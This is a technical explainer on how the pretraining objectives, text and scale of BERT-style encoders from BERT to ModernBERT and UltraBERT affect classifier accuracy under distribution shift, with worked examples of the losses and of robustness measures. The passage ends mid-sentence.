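# How pretraining choices affect the robustness of BERT-style text classifiers under distribution shift

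## What is a BERT-style classifier, and what is distribution shift?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "harmful" or "harmless" for a forum post. BERT-style classifiers base this decision on the output of an encoder, a neural network that reads the whole input in both directions and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment. They are named after BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Google researchers introduced in 2018. Later models of this type include RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT.

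Developers train a BERT-style classifier in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, the developer adds a small classification layer and continues training on labelled examples. The classifier usually does well on new text from the same source as those examples, but often does worse on text from other sources. Distribution shift is the difference between the text used for fine-tuning and the text the classifier is later applied to, and a classifier is robust if it loses little accuracy under that shift. Pretrained networks differ in the text, scale and prediction task of their pretraining, and any of these could affect how much accuracy the classifier loses.

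### How a review becomes a label

A tokenizer splits a review such as "Slow at first, but the ending is superb" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so a common word can stay whole while a rare surname is split into several. It also put a special classification token in front of every input. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and the segment it belongs to. The segment vector matters only when the input is a pair of texts.

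At this point the vector for "slow" is the same in every review that opens with the word. The transformer layers make each vector contextual, meaning that it depends on the other tokens in the input. In each layer, an operation called self-attention computes, for every token, a set of weights over all the tokens in the input, and uses those weights to mix information from them into the token's vector. The vector for "slow" then depends on "at first" and "but", and after enough layers it can reflect a complaint that the reviewer goes on to withdraw. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and about 110 million weights; the larger has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and about 340 million weights.

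Only one of the final vectors goes into the classification, the one at the position of the classification token. Call it h. (Some later classifiers use an average over all the token vectors instead, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.) The classification layer multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a vector b, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = softmax(Wh + b)

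Here x is the text and y is the class. With K classes and vectors of length H, the matrix W has K rows and H columns. The vector z = Wh + b then contains one score per class, and softmax gives class k the probability exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Suppose the review's scores are −0.6 for "negative" and 1.9 for "positive". The probability of "positive" is then e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^−0.6), or about 0.92, and the program outputs "positive". Devlin and colleagues omitted b from the formula, but many implementations include it.

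Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets a higher probability. For each labelled example, the training procedure computes a loss, −log p(correct class | x), which is much larger for confident mistakes. In the case above, the loss is about 0.08 if the review is positive and about 2.6 if it is negative. The procedure then adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower the loss. In the smaller BERT with two classes, only the 1,538 numbers in W and b start from scratch. The other 110 million start at their pretrained values but also change during fine-tuning. In BERT's case they need to change because, as Devlin and colleagues noted, the vector of the classification token is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Linear probing, an alternative that takes less compute, trains only W and b and leaves the pretrained weights fixed.

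A fine-tuned classifier therefore depends on both its pretraining text and its labelled examples. Pretraining sets the initial weights using text that may cover many subjects and styles. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of the weights to fit whatever separates the classes in a much smaller labelled set.

### Why encoders serve as classifiers

One reason is that an encoder's vector for each word can use context from both sides. In "The ending is anything but superb", a left-to-right network, the design behind GPT and most chatbots, computes its vector for "anything" without access to "but superb". Its vector for the last token can draw on the whole sentence, but the earlier vectors it relies on were each computed without the words that follow. Devlin and colleagues argued that this restriction is sub-optimal for judging sentences and can be very harmful in tasks that label individual words. In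 *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) later trained encoders and left-to-right models on identical data and still found the encoders better at classification.

Another reason is that an encoder needs only one pass over the input for each decision, whereas a generative model writes its verdict token by token, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built a guardrail, a program that screens the requests people send to a large language model and the replies it returns, on the 395-million-weight version of ModernBERT. One pass produces h, and three separate linear layers use it to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the reply is harmful. By Na's count, a generative guardrail that writes T tokens of reasoning first needs at least T + 1 passes through a larger network. With T in the hundreds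 or so and a model of 1.24 billion weights, it needs about two orders of magnitude more computation, at similar accuracy on the moderation benchmarks in the study. The count probably overstates the difference, since it assumes a full pass over the input for every new token, and generative models normally store and reuse earlier computations. The delay is harder to avoid because each token depends on the one before it.

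Encoders also need few labelled examples. One benchmark task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has only 2,500 training pairs. On test pairs from the same benchmark, the larger BERT reached 70.1% accuracy in 2018, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier system. Most of the learning had already happened during pretraining, on some 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone starting from their pretrained model could replicate any result in the paper within a few hours of fine-tuning on a single graphics processor.

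These advantages have kept encoders in use long after generative models took over most other language tasks. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025, when the model was more than six years old, though the count reflects automated pipelines more than individual people. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) described encoders as the backbone of classification wherever volume is high or answers must come quickly. Guardrails are one such use. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents an encoder that, in a single pass, judges the safety of a prompt or a reply, sorts the harm into 14 categories and looks for 11 strategies for evading a model's safety rules. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines moderation with the detection of personal data, and lists existing encoders with narrower uses, including a DeBERTaV3 model that detects attempts to smuggle instructions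 into a prompt.

A second large use is selecting training text for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered a pretraining corpus to remove text relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents with almost no computation, and a ModernBERT classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 documents, checked those with suspect terms. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the language model. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced a family of English and French language models, rated web pages for quality with a classifier built on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The team chose XLM-R over DeBERTaV3, which they considered stronger, partly because DeBERTaV3 would have been slower at that scale.

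Although BERT-style classifiers take relatively little compute, they can still be too slow for very large jobs. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish project, fine-tuned a BERT model to rate documents but found that, at about 96 documents a second, it was too slow to filter a whole corpus. The team used BERT to label about 480,000 documents, then trained fastText, a much simpler word-based classifier, to imitate it. FastText agreed with BERT on 94.4% of the documents in a fresh batch and ran about 90 times faster.

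### What can shift

These filters also show why a good score on familiar text is not enough. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change only the presentation and preserve the information. Three BERT-sized classifiers, which score documents for educational value from 0 to 5, all gave the rewritten versions higher average scores. With an admission threshold of 3, the classifiers admitted roughly 5% to 7% of the rewritten documents whose originals had scored 2 or lower. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a better-organised page can teach more. But the classifiers were trained on web pages as people wrote them, where an encyclopaedic style and educational content tend to occur together, and the rewriting added the style whether or not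 the content was educational.

A classifier is fine-tuned on examples from a distribution p_ft(x, y) over texts x and labels y, then applied to texts from p_test(x, y). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), they can differ in which texts occur, in which label goes with a given text, or in both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) uses this factorisation to classify the experiments in more than 400 papers.

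A change in p(x) alone is usually called covariate shift: the texts are different, but the labelling rule stays the same. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on one-sentence snippets from professional film critics may be applied to long reviews by ordinary viewers. The vocabulary, length and amount of plot summary all change, but praise is still labelled positive. This is the kind of shift studied most in robustness experiments.

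The mix of groups or labels can change too. Hupkes and colleagues cite toxicity classifiers that gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" appeared so often in abusive comments in the labelled data. Harmless comments containing the word were scarce in fine-tuning, but they are common on a forum where gay users write about their own lives. A change in the proportions of the labels is less visible, but its effect can be calculated. Suppose the fine-tuning data are half positive and half negative, and a certain lukewarm review is equally likely to appear among the positive reviews and the negative ones. The correct probability of "positive" is then 0.5. On a website where 90% of reviews are positive, the correct probability for the same review is 0.9, by Bayes' rule, and a classifier that still outputs 0.5 is wrong. So p(y | x) can change without any change in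 what counts as a positive review.

In other cases the labelling rule, p(y | x), changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but a compliment in a mascara review. If the text contains no clue to the product, a more robust classifier won't help, because the same input needs two different labels. A developer can fine-tune again on the new domain or add the product category to the input. Adding the category turns the problem back into a change in p(x). Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(y | x) "label shift", but many others call it "concept shift" and use "label shift" for a change in label proportions.

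Real changes of domain usually mix these types of shift. A move from film reviews to restaurant reviews brings new words, probably a different proportion of negative reviews, and a few expressions whose meaning is reversed. Researchers who treat the move as a change in p(x) alone are making an assumption, though usually a reasonable one.

It also matters where the shifted text comes from. Natural shifts arise between texts that people wrote for their own purposes. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, built a benchmark entirely from natural shifts. They paired the critics' snippets with the lay reviews and telephone transcripts with letters, and they split restaurant reviews by cuisine and news articles by publisher. Those are shifts of style, topic and source. Other researchers split text by date, fine-tuning on older documents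 and testing on newer ones. A natural shift does not always reduce accuracy. For example, BERT fine-tuned on the telephone transcripts was about as accurate on the letters.

A challenge set, by contrast, is built by an experimenter who suspects that classifiers rely on a particular shortcut and writes or selects examples on which it fails. For instance, a classifier that takes shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another will wrongly conclude that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". A low score on such a set is good evidence that the classifier uses the shortcut, but a poor guide to how often it will err in ordinary use, where pairs like this are rare. To make adversarial edits, a person or program inserts phrases, paraphrases or deletes words in a given text until the classifier's answer changes. Hendrycks and colleagues left these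 edits out, arguing that they often have little to do with real-world performance. That is reasonable for film reviews, whose writers have no interest in misleading a classifier, but less so for guardrails and corpus filters. Some people who write to a guardrail are trying to get past it, so their edits are part of the distribution it will be used on.

### New to which training stage?

Unlike a classifier trained from scratch, a pretrained classifier is trained on two bodies of text, the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning data, so "out of distribution" can mean different from either one. Most experiments define in-distribution (ID) text as text from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) text as text from a different source, even if the pretraining corpus contained similar text.

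Text that is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a fine-tuned classifier often resembles text in its encoder's pretraining data. An encyclopaedia article is OOD for a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, yet English Wikipedia made up about three quarters of BERT's pretraining corpus. Weller and colleagues released encoders in 2025 with a full public list of their training data. The first stage of pretraining included some 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts, along with news, scientific papers, computer code and books. Reddit comments would be OOD for a classifier built on one of these encoders and fine-tuned on film reviews, even though the encoder was pretrained on a large amount of similar text. The list also includes Flan, a collection of labelled language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, so an encoder may have been trained on labelled examples of a task before fine-tuning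 began.

Nobody outside ModernBERT's development team can carry out this check on it, because, as Weller and colleagues and Antoun and colleagues note, its training data are not public. Without the check, it is hard to tell why one encoder loses less accuracy on OOD text than another after the same fine-tuning. Its pretraining may have produced features that carry over to unfamiliar writing, or it may simply have included more writing like the test set. Hupkes and colleagues therefore put experiments that compare BERT with RoBERTa on shifted test sets in a separate category, with one shift between pretraining and fine-tuning and another between fine-tuning and test. Either advantage helps a developer who knows what text the classifier will receive, but only features that carry over offer much protection when that text is unknown.

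## How do BERT, RoBERTa and later encoders differ in pretraining?

BERT was pretrained on two tasks, masked language modelling (MLM) and next-sentence prediction. Some later encoders kept MLM and others replaced it, but most dropped next-sentence prediction. They usually also differed from BERT in their pretraining text, vocabulary and amount of training.

### BERT's two tasks

In MLM, a program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random and corrupts most of them, and the encoder predicts what the selected tokens originally were. Let x be the original passage, x̃ the corrupted version and M the set of selected positions. The loss is

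L_MLM = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(x_i | x̃)

The model predicts the token at position i from h_i, the encoder's final vector at that position. In outline, each token v in the vocabulary has a learned vector e_v and gets the score e_v · h_i. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does in the classification layer.

Devlin and colleagues illustrated the task with the sentence "my dog is hairy", in which the program selects "hairy" for prediction. Suppose it replaces the word with a special mask token, and the encoder gives "friendly" a probability of 0.10 and "hairy" 0.04. The loss is −log 0.04, or about 3.2. Training then adjusts the weights to make "hairy" more probable in this context, and at a probability of 0.20 the loss would be about 1.6. No encoder can predict such words reliably, but to keep the average loss low over billions of words, it needs features that capture both that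 an adjective fits here and that dogs are more often hairy than, say, metallic.

The mask token never occurs in fine-tuning text, so an encoder trained to predict only at mask tokens would later face a different kind of input. To reduce this mismatch, BERT's pretraining replaced only 80% of the selected tokens with the mask token. It replaced another 10% with a random word ("my dog is hairy" became "my dog is apple") and left the last 10% unchanged. The encoder had to predict the original word in all three cases. In a passage of 512 tokens, this rule selects about 77, of which about 61 become mask tokens, 8 become random words and 8 stay the same. Since any ordinary-looking word may be wrong, the encoder has to build a vector from context for every token, not only the masked ones.

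The exact proportions mattered little. Devlin and colleagues pretrained several variants with different proportions and fine-tuned them on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 84.2% with the 80/10/10 rule, 84.3% with mask tokens alone and 83.6% with random words alone.

For next-sentence prediction, BERT was given two stretches of text and predicted whether the second followed the first in the original document. For example, "The man went to the store" might be paired with the sentence that followed it, "He bought a gallon of milk", or with an unrelated one, "Penguins are flightless birds". Half of the pairs were genuine. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on this task, perhaps because a change of topic is usually enough to identify a false pair.

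Left-to-right models such as GPT use causal language modelling (CLM) instead, in which the network predicts every token from the tokens before it:

L_CLM = −Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Causal language modeling (CLM) trains a model to predict every token, while masked language modeling (MLM) trains it to predict only 15% of them. However, a CLM model can't use the words that follow the one it is predicting. Devlin and colleagues pretrained a left-to-right model and an MLM model on BERT's text, both without next-sentence prediction. The left-to-right model scored 82.1% on MNLI, and the MLM model scored 83.9%.

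### What RoBERTa changed

RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers released in 2019, has BERT's architecture and MLM loss. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) tested several of BERT's other pretraining choices one at a time, using the 12-layer model and BERT's 16 GB of text.

BERT's program chose the masks once, before training began. It made ten copies of the text with different masks, and training went through the text about 40 times, so it used each masked version about four times. Liu and colleagues drew new masks each time a passage was used, which they called dynamic masking. Accuracy on MNLI was 84.0% with dynamic masking and 84.3% with fixed masks. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, it was 92.9% with dynamic masking and 92.5% with fixed masks. These differences are too small to mean much, though fixed masks would repeat more often in a longer training run.

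Dropping next-sentence prediction helped slightly in Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of BERT. The model scored 84.0% on MNLI with BERT's paired segments and both losses, and 84.7% with up to 512 tokens of continuous text and no next-sentence loss. Devlin and colleagues had found the opposite: removing next-sentence prediction lowered scores from 84.4% to 83.9% on MNLI and from 88.4% to 84.9% on a question-answering task. Liu and colleagues suggested that the earlier experiment may have removed the loss but kept the paired segments, so that the encoder still trained on shorter stretches of connected text without any benefit from the loss.

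RoBERTa also used larger batches than BERT, processing about 8,000 passages before each weight update instead of 256. With computation held constant, batches of 256, about 2,000 and about 8,000 gave 84.7%, 85.2% and 84.6% accuracy on MNLI. Liu and colleagues chose the largest size because large batches are easier to divide among many processors.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens built from characters, while RoBERTa's has 50,000 built from bytes, the units in which computers store text. Any string is a sequence of bytes, so RoBERTa can represent an emoji or an unfamiliar script without using an "unknown" token. This might help with unfamiliar text, though Liu and colleagues adopted the byte vocabulary for its generality. It did slightly worse on some tasks in their early experiments.

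RoBERTa also used more pretraining text than BERT, about 160 GB in total. This text combined BERT's books and Wikipedia with 76 GB of news articles published online between 2016 and 2019, 38 GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and 31 GB of web text selected for its resemblance to stories.

Liu and colleagues measured the combined effect by pretraining 24-layer models in steps. The published BERT of that size had scored 86.6% on MNLI. The new recipe, still with BERT's 16 GB of text and 100,000 updates, reached 89.0%. Adding the other text without changing the number of updates raised the score to 89.3%. Training for 300,000 updates raised it to 90.0%, and training for 500,000 raised it to 90.2%. Of the total 3.6-point gain, 2.4 points came with the recipe, 0.3 with the added text and 0.9 with longer training. The 2.7-point gain on SST-2 split similarly, into 1.6, 0.3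 and 0.8 points.

The recipe step also included more training. Its 100,000 batches of 8,000 passages make 800 million passages, about 3.2 times as many as BERT processed. RoBERTa's passages were full length throughout, while BERT's had only 128 tokens for the first 90% of training. None of the individual changes had moved the smaller model's MNLI score by more than a point, so a good part of the 2.4 points may reflect the additional training.

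The 0.3 points credited to added text may understate its benefit. A run of 100,000 updates processes roughly 420 billion tokens, or about a hundred passes through the 16 GB corpus but only about ten through the 160 GB one. Liu and colleagues did not try 500,000 updates on the small corpus. If training beyond a hundred passes on that corpus would have helped little, then some of the 0.9 points credited to longer training depended on having the larger corpus. They also noted that their experiment does not separate the effect of the corpus's size from that of its diversity.

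These are in-distribution scores, so they don't measure whether news and web text helped more on unfamiliar kinds of writing, where one would expect a broader corpus to help.

### Smaller encoders: ALBERT and DistilBERT

RoBERTa used more compute for training, while other work tried to make BERT smaller. *ALBERT* (2019) did so mainly by sharing parameters across layers. It applies one layer's weights 12 times, feeding each output into the next application, whereas each of BERT's 12 layers has its own weights.

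Each of the smaller BERT's 12 layers has about 7.1 million weights, for a total of about 85 million, and the table of token vectors adds another 23 million. The smallest ALBERT has layers of the same width but stores only one set of 7.1 million weights for all of them. It also shrinks the table to about 4 million weights by giving each token 128 numbers instead of 768 and expanding them afterwards, which brings its total to about 11 million. *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) reports similar totals of 11.1 million for the smallest ALBERT and 108.9 million for the smaller BERT.

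Sharing weights across layers saves memory but hardly any computation, because every input still goes through 12 layers. The largest ALBERT has only 206 million weights, fewer than the larger BERT, but it represents each token with 4,096 numbers and took a great deal of computation to train. ALBERT also replaced next-sentence prediction with a harder task, in which the model judges whether two consecutive segments from one document are in the right order. It can therefore no longer rely on a change of topic to find the answer.

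DistilBERT, by contrast, has six layers with separate weights. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained it by distillation, in which a small "student" network imitates a larger "teacher", in this case BERT. When BERT fills the gap in "my dog is …", it gives a probability t_v to every token v in the vocabulary. The student produces its own probabilities s_v, and the distillation loss is smallest when they match the teacher's:

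L_distil = −Σ_v t_v log s_v

Ordinary MLM rewards the model only for predicting the word that was in the text. Distillation also teaches the student that "friendly" would have been a good guess and "metallic" a poor one. Sanh and colleagues combined a distillation loss with the usual MLM loss and a third loss that aligns the student's internal vectors with the teacher's. The resulting model, DistilBERT, was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of BERT's performance on language-understanding tasks. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) describes DistilBERT as having 66 million weights and being built without next-sentence prediction. Comparing it with BERT therefore tests differences in training as well as size.

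### Detecting replaced words: ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3

With MLM, the encoder processes a whole passage but learns only from its predictions at 15% of the tokens. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong et al., 2020) proposed replaced-token detection (RTD), in which the encoder makes a prediction at every position.

RTD uses two networks. A small one, the generator, does ordinary MLM. It might read "my dog is …" and fill the gap with "friendly", a word sampled from its predicted probabilities. The main encoder, the discriminator, then reads "my dog is friendly" and estimates for each token the probability D_i that it is the original. With y_i = 1 for original tokens and y_i = 0 for replaced ones, its loss is

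L_RTD = −Σ_i [y_i log D_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − D_i)]

Suppose the discriminator assigns "my", "dog" and "is" probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 of being original, and assigns "friendly" 0.40. The first three tokens together contribute about 0.08 to the loss, and "friendly" contributes −log 0.60, or about 0.51. If the generator had produced the original word, "hairy", the correct label for that token would have been "original".

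The two networks train together on L_MLM + λL_RTD, where λ is a fixed weight. The generator is trained only to predict the missing word, not to fool the discriminator. As it improves, its replacements become more plausible and harder for the discriminator to detect. Clark and colleagues got the best results with a generator between a quarter and a half of the discriminator's size, and suggested that a stronger one might make the discriminator's task too difficult. After pretraining, they discarded the generator and fine-tuned the discriminator.

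On BERT's text and with the same computation, the 110-million-weight ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2, while Clark and colleagues' own BERT scored 82.2. To find the source of the gain, they pretrained three hybrids between the two methods, starting from a full RTD score of 85.0 in this experiment:

- RTD with a loss only at the 15% of positions that the program had selected scored 82.4, which removes nearly the whole advantage.
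- MLM with the generator's words in place of mask tokens also scored 82.4, so the absence of mask tokens from fine-tuning text had cost BERT only about 0.2 points.
- MLM with the generator's words and a prediction at every position scored 84.3.

Learning from every token therefore explains most of ELECTRA's gain, and an MLM-like task could achieve most of that gain too. The remaining 0.7 points, from 84.3 to 85.0, are harder to explain. Clark and colleagues thought RTD may use a network's weights better because the encoder doesn't have to model the probability of every possible word. In support, they found that the advantage was larger in small models and persisted when those models' scores had nearly stopped improving with training.

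DeBERTaV3, from Microsoft, combined RTD with a different way of handling word order. Because BERT sums its token and position vectors at the start, a single list of numbers represents both in every layer. The earlier DeBERTa keeps content and position apart. When it computes how much token i should draw on token j, it adds three terms:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j + q_i · k′_{i−j} + k_j · q′_{j−i}

The vectors q and k come from the content of the tokens, and q′ and k′ from the distance between them. The first term depends on the content of both words. The other two combine one word's content with the distance, so the network can learn, for example, that "not" matters much more to the next few words than to a word forty tokens later.

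He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, replaced DeBERTa's MLM with RTD. On Wikipedia and books alone, this raised the 12-layer model's MNLI accuracy from 86.3% to 88.8%. They then traced a weakness of ELECTRA to the table of token vectors, which its two networks share. MLM tends to give words of similar meaning similar vectors, because they fit the same gaps. RTD tends to push such words apart, because the discriminator has to notice when one has replaced another. Giving each network its own table lowered accuracy to 88.3%. In the solution He and colleagues adopted, the discriminator uses the generator's table plus a correction of its own:

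E_D = E_G + E_Δ

The RTD loss changes only the correction E_Δ and can't disturb E_G. Accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The released DeBERTaV3 models trained on 160 GB of text, the same amount as RoBERTa, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. With a vocabulary this large, model size depends heavily on whether the token table is counted. The layers of the 12-layer model have 86 million weights, as many as those of BERT or RoBERTa, but the token table adds about 98 million more. Each input uses only the table rows for its own tokens, so computation does not increase in proportion to the total number of weights.

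### ModernBERT and the encoders of 2025 and 2026

Few developers worked on encoders in the years after DeBERTaV3, while generative language models advanced quickly. ModernBERT applied several of those advances to encoders. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT and RoBERTa. ModernBERT can usually read a long review whole, while a classifier built on BERT has to cut it or split it into pieces and may lose the verdict at the end.

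Full self-attention compares every token with every other, so a text 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons. To reduce this computation, ModernBERT uses full attention in only every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it. ModernBERT is pretrained with MLM but not next-sentence prediction, and it masks 30% of the tokens, whereas BERT selected 15%. A higher rate gives more predictions per passage but leaves less context for making them.

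ModernBERT and RoBERTa were both trained on about 2 trillion tokens. RoBERTa's total comes from 500,000 updates, each on 8,000 passages of 512 tokens, and its training repeated the same 160 GB of text dozens of times. If ModernBERT's corpus was as large as its token count implies, its advantage is that more of its training text was new.

Ettin, a set of open encoders that Weller and colleagues released in 2025, follows ModernBERT's design in several sizes. Other teams have adapted the design to new languages. mmBERT (2025) covers more than 1,800 languages, and *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) introduces Icelandic encoders with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The largest Icelandic model had only about 9 billion distinct tokens to train on, so it went through them 8.9 times. The Icelandic models have the same shapes as Ettin's English ones, so researchers can compare languages while keeping the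 architecture fixed.

Some recent encoders train with CLM before switching to MLM. *MoganBert-TR*, the Turkish project, did this from scratch, while *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applies the same order to encoders that have already completed their pretraining. Both tasks can use the same weights, so the developer only has to change which tokens each position may draw on and which tokens the network predicts. *Avey-B* (2026) makes a bigger change by using an architecture other than the transformer.

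In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) questioned two assumptions behind ModernBERT's recipe. They trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. MLM loss kept falling, but accuracy after fine-tuning levelled off between 1 and 2 trillion tokens. Lower masking rates were better for classification once training had run long enough for scores to settle. The 150-million-weight encoder scored 89.5 on GLUE with 6% masking and 88.3 with 30%. Higher rates had done better in earlier experiments, probably because those stopped after 10 to 100 billion tokens, when an encoder that makes more predictions per passage is still ahead.

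Higher masking rates did help with retrieval, the task of finding documents relevant to a query. UltraBERT therefore mixes passages masked at 5% and at 50%, and gives each kind its own output layer for predicting words. Park and colleagues made the 150- and 380-million-weight versions by removing weights from a 1.3-billion-weight encoder and then distilling. They applied the distillation loss only to the lightly masked passages.

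RTD has a related weakness at retrieval. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *ModernELECTRA* that RTD trains the network to predict only one bit per token, "original" or "replaced", so the final vectors need not record which word was at each position. They cite a test by Warner and colleagues in which the smaller DeBERTaV3 scored 20.2 on a retrieval benchmark and BERT scored 38.9, although DeBERTaV3 is the stronger classifier. ModernELECTRA combines RTD with a second task, in which the network reconstructs each token from the final vectors at the two ends of a window of 3 to 12 tokens around it. The 31-million-weight English model scored 86.0 on GLUE, against 83.5 for an Ettin encoder of about the same size. The two models differ in more than their objective, so the added task can't explain the whole difference in scores.

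### The models side by side

The table lists the main English encoders. For families with several sizes, it includes the usual smaller and larger models. M stands for million.

| Encoder | Year | Objective | Pretraining text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | MLM and next-sentence prediction | Books and English Wikipedia, 16 GB | 110M; 340M |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | MLM | BERT's text, news, web pages and stories, 160 GB | 124M; 355M |
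| ALBERT | 2019 | MLM and sentence order | Books and English Wikipedia, 16 GB | 11M; 206M |
| DistilBERT | 2019 | MLM and distillation from BERT | Same as BERT | 66M |
| ELECTRA | 2020 | RTD | Smaller model: BERT's text, 3.3 billion tokens. Larger model: also web pages and news, 33 billion tokens | 110M; 335M |
| DeBERTaV3 | 2021 | RTD | 160 GB, as for RoBERTa | 184M; about 435M |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | MLM, 30% masked | Not public, 2 trillion tokens | 150M; 395M |
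| UltraBERT | 2026 | MLM, 5% and 50% masked, with distillation | 2 trillion tokens | 150M; 380M |
| ModernELECTRA | 2026 | RTD and window reconstruction | About 1 trillion tokens | 31M |

For the encoders up to 2021, the amounts of text are corpus sizes, and training went through each corpus many times. From ModernBERT on, they are instead the total number of tokens processed in training, including any repeats.

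Almost any two rows differ in several ways, and the table leaves out vocabulary, batch size and context length. BERT and RoBERTa share an architecture and an MLM loss, but RoBERTa had far more training and used ten times as much text, of more kinds. If it loses less accuracy on unfamiliar text, any of these differences could be the reason. In Liu and colleagues' stepwise experiment, the added text accounted for only 0.3 of the 3.6 points gained on MNLI, which is a reason to doubt the most obvious explanation, the variety of the corpus.

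RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 were pretrained on the same amount of text, for the same number of updates and with batches of about the same size. But DeBERTaV3 has a different objective, a different form of attention and a vocabulary more than twice as large. If it outperforms RoBERTa, that is therefore not evidence for its objective, replaced token detection (RTD), in particular. Comparing the two sizes of ELECTRA doesn't isolate the effect of model size either, because the larger model was also trained on ten times as much text.

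The smaller BERT and the smaller ELECTRA offer the closest to a fair test of the pretraining objective, since they share the same text, size and most of their architecture. But the released models come from separate training runs with different settings, which can matter as much as the objective. The larger BERT that Clark and colleagues trained as a baseline scored 87.2 on GLUE, while a RoBERTa model trained with slightly less computation scored 87.9. Clark and colleagues suspected that their settings or choice of text had lowered the baseline's score. To isolate one cause, researchers have to pretrain both encoders on the same text, as Antoun and colleagues did in 2025 to compare the designs of ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3.

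## How is robustness to distribution shift measured?

Most measures of robustness use a classifier's accuracy on text from the same source as its fine-tuning data and its accuracy on text from elsewhere. Researchers combine these two numbers in different ways, and which of two encoders counts as more robust can depend on the method they use. The choice of test set matters at least as much, since low accuracy on new text may be due to the text being unfamiliar or simply hard to classify.

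### Three measures from two scores

Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the predicted class matches the label in the dataset. Let A_ID be a classifier's accuracy on in-distribution text and A_OOD its accuracy on out-of-distribution text. The simplest measure of robustness is A_OOD itself. Two others compare it with A_ID:

generalisation gap = A_ID − A_OOD

relative decline = (A_ID − A_OOD) / A_ID

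Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on SST-2, which contains snippets from film critics' reviews, and tested them on IMDb, which contains longer reviews by ordinary viewers. The larger BERT model scored 93.6% on SST-2 and 88.3% on IMDb, a gap of 5.3 points and a relative decline of 5.7% (5.3 / 93.6). The larger RoBERTa model scored 95.6% and 92.8%, a gap of 2.8 points and a relative decline of 2.9%. RoBERTa does better on IMDb accuracy, gap and relative decline.

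RoBERTa lost about half as much accuracy as BERT, whether measured by the gap or by relative decline. The difference between the models is smaller when measured by the relative increase in error rate. BERT's error rate rose 83%, from 6.4% to 11.7%, and RoBERTa's rose 64%, from 4.4% to 7.2%.

OOD accuracy matters most to a developer choosing a classifier for the new text. The gap is more useful for judging how far an ID score can be trusted, but it means little on its own. A program that answers "positive" to every review scores 50% on any balanced test set, so its gap is zero. Relative decline has the same flaw, and it also ignores the accuracy of random guessing. If a two-class classifier falls from 90% to 70%, its relative decline is 22%, but it has lost half of its advantage over random guessing.

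### Is the text unfamiliar or just hard?

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrated a problem with the gap. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the gap is 15 points in each case. Suppose also that the same model would have scored 80 on B if trained on B, and 70 on C if trained on C. Then the model trained on A does 5 points worse on B than one trained on B, but 5 points better on C than one trained on C.

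Calderon and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the target drop. Let A_S→T be the accuracy of a model trained on source domain S and tested on target domain T. Then

target drop = A_T→T − A_S→T

and the generalisation gap, which they call the source drop, splits into two parts:

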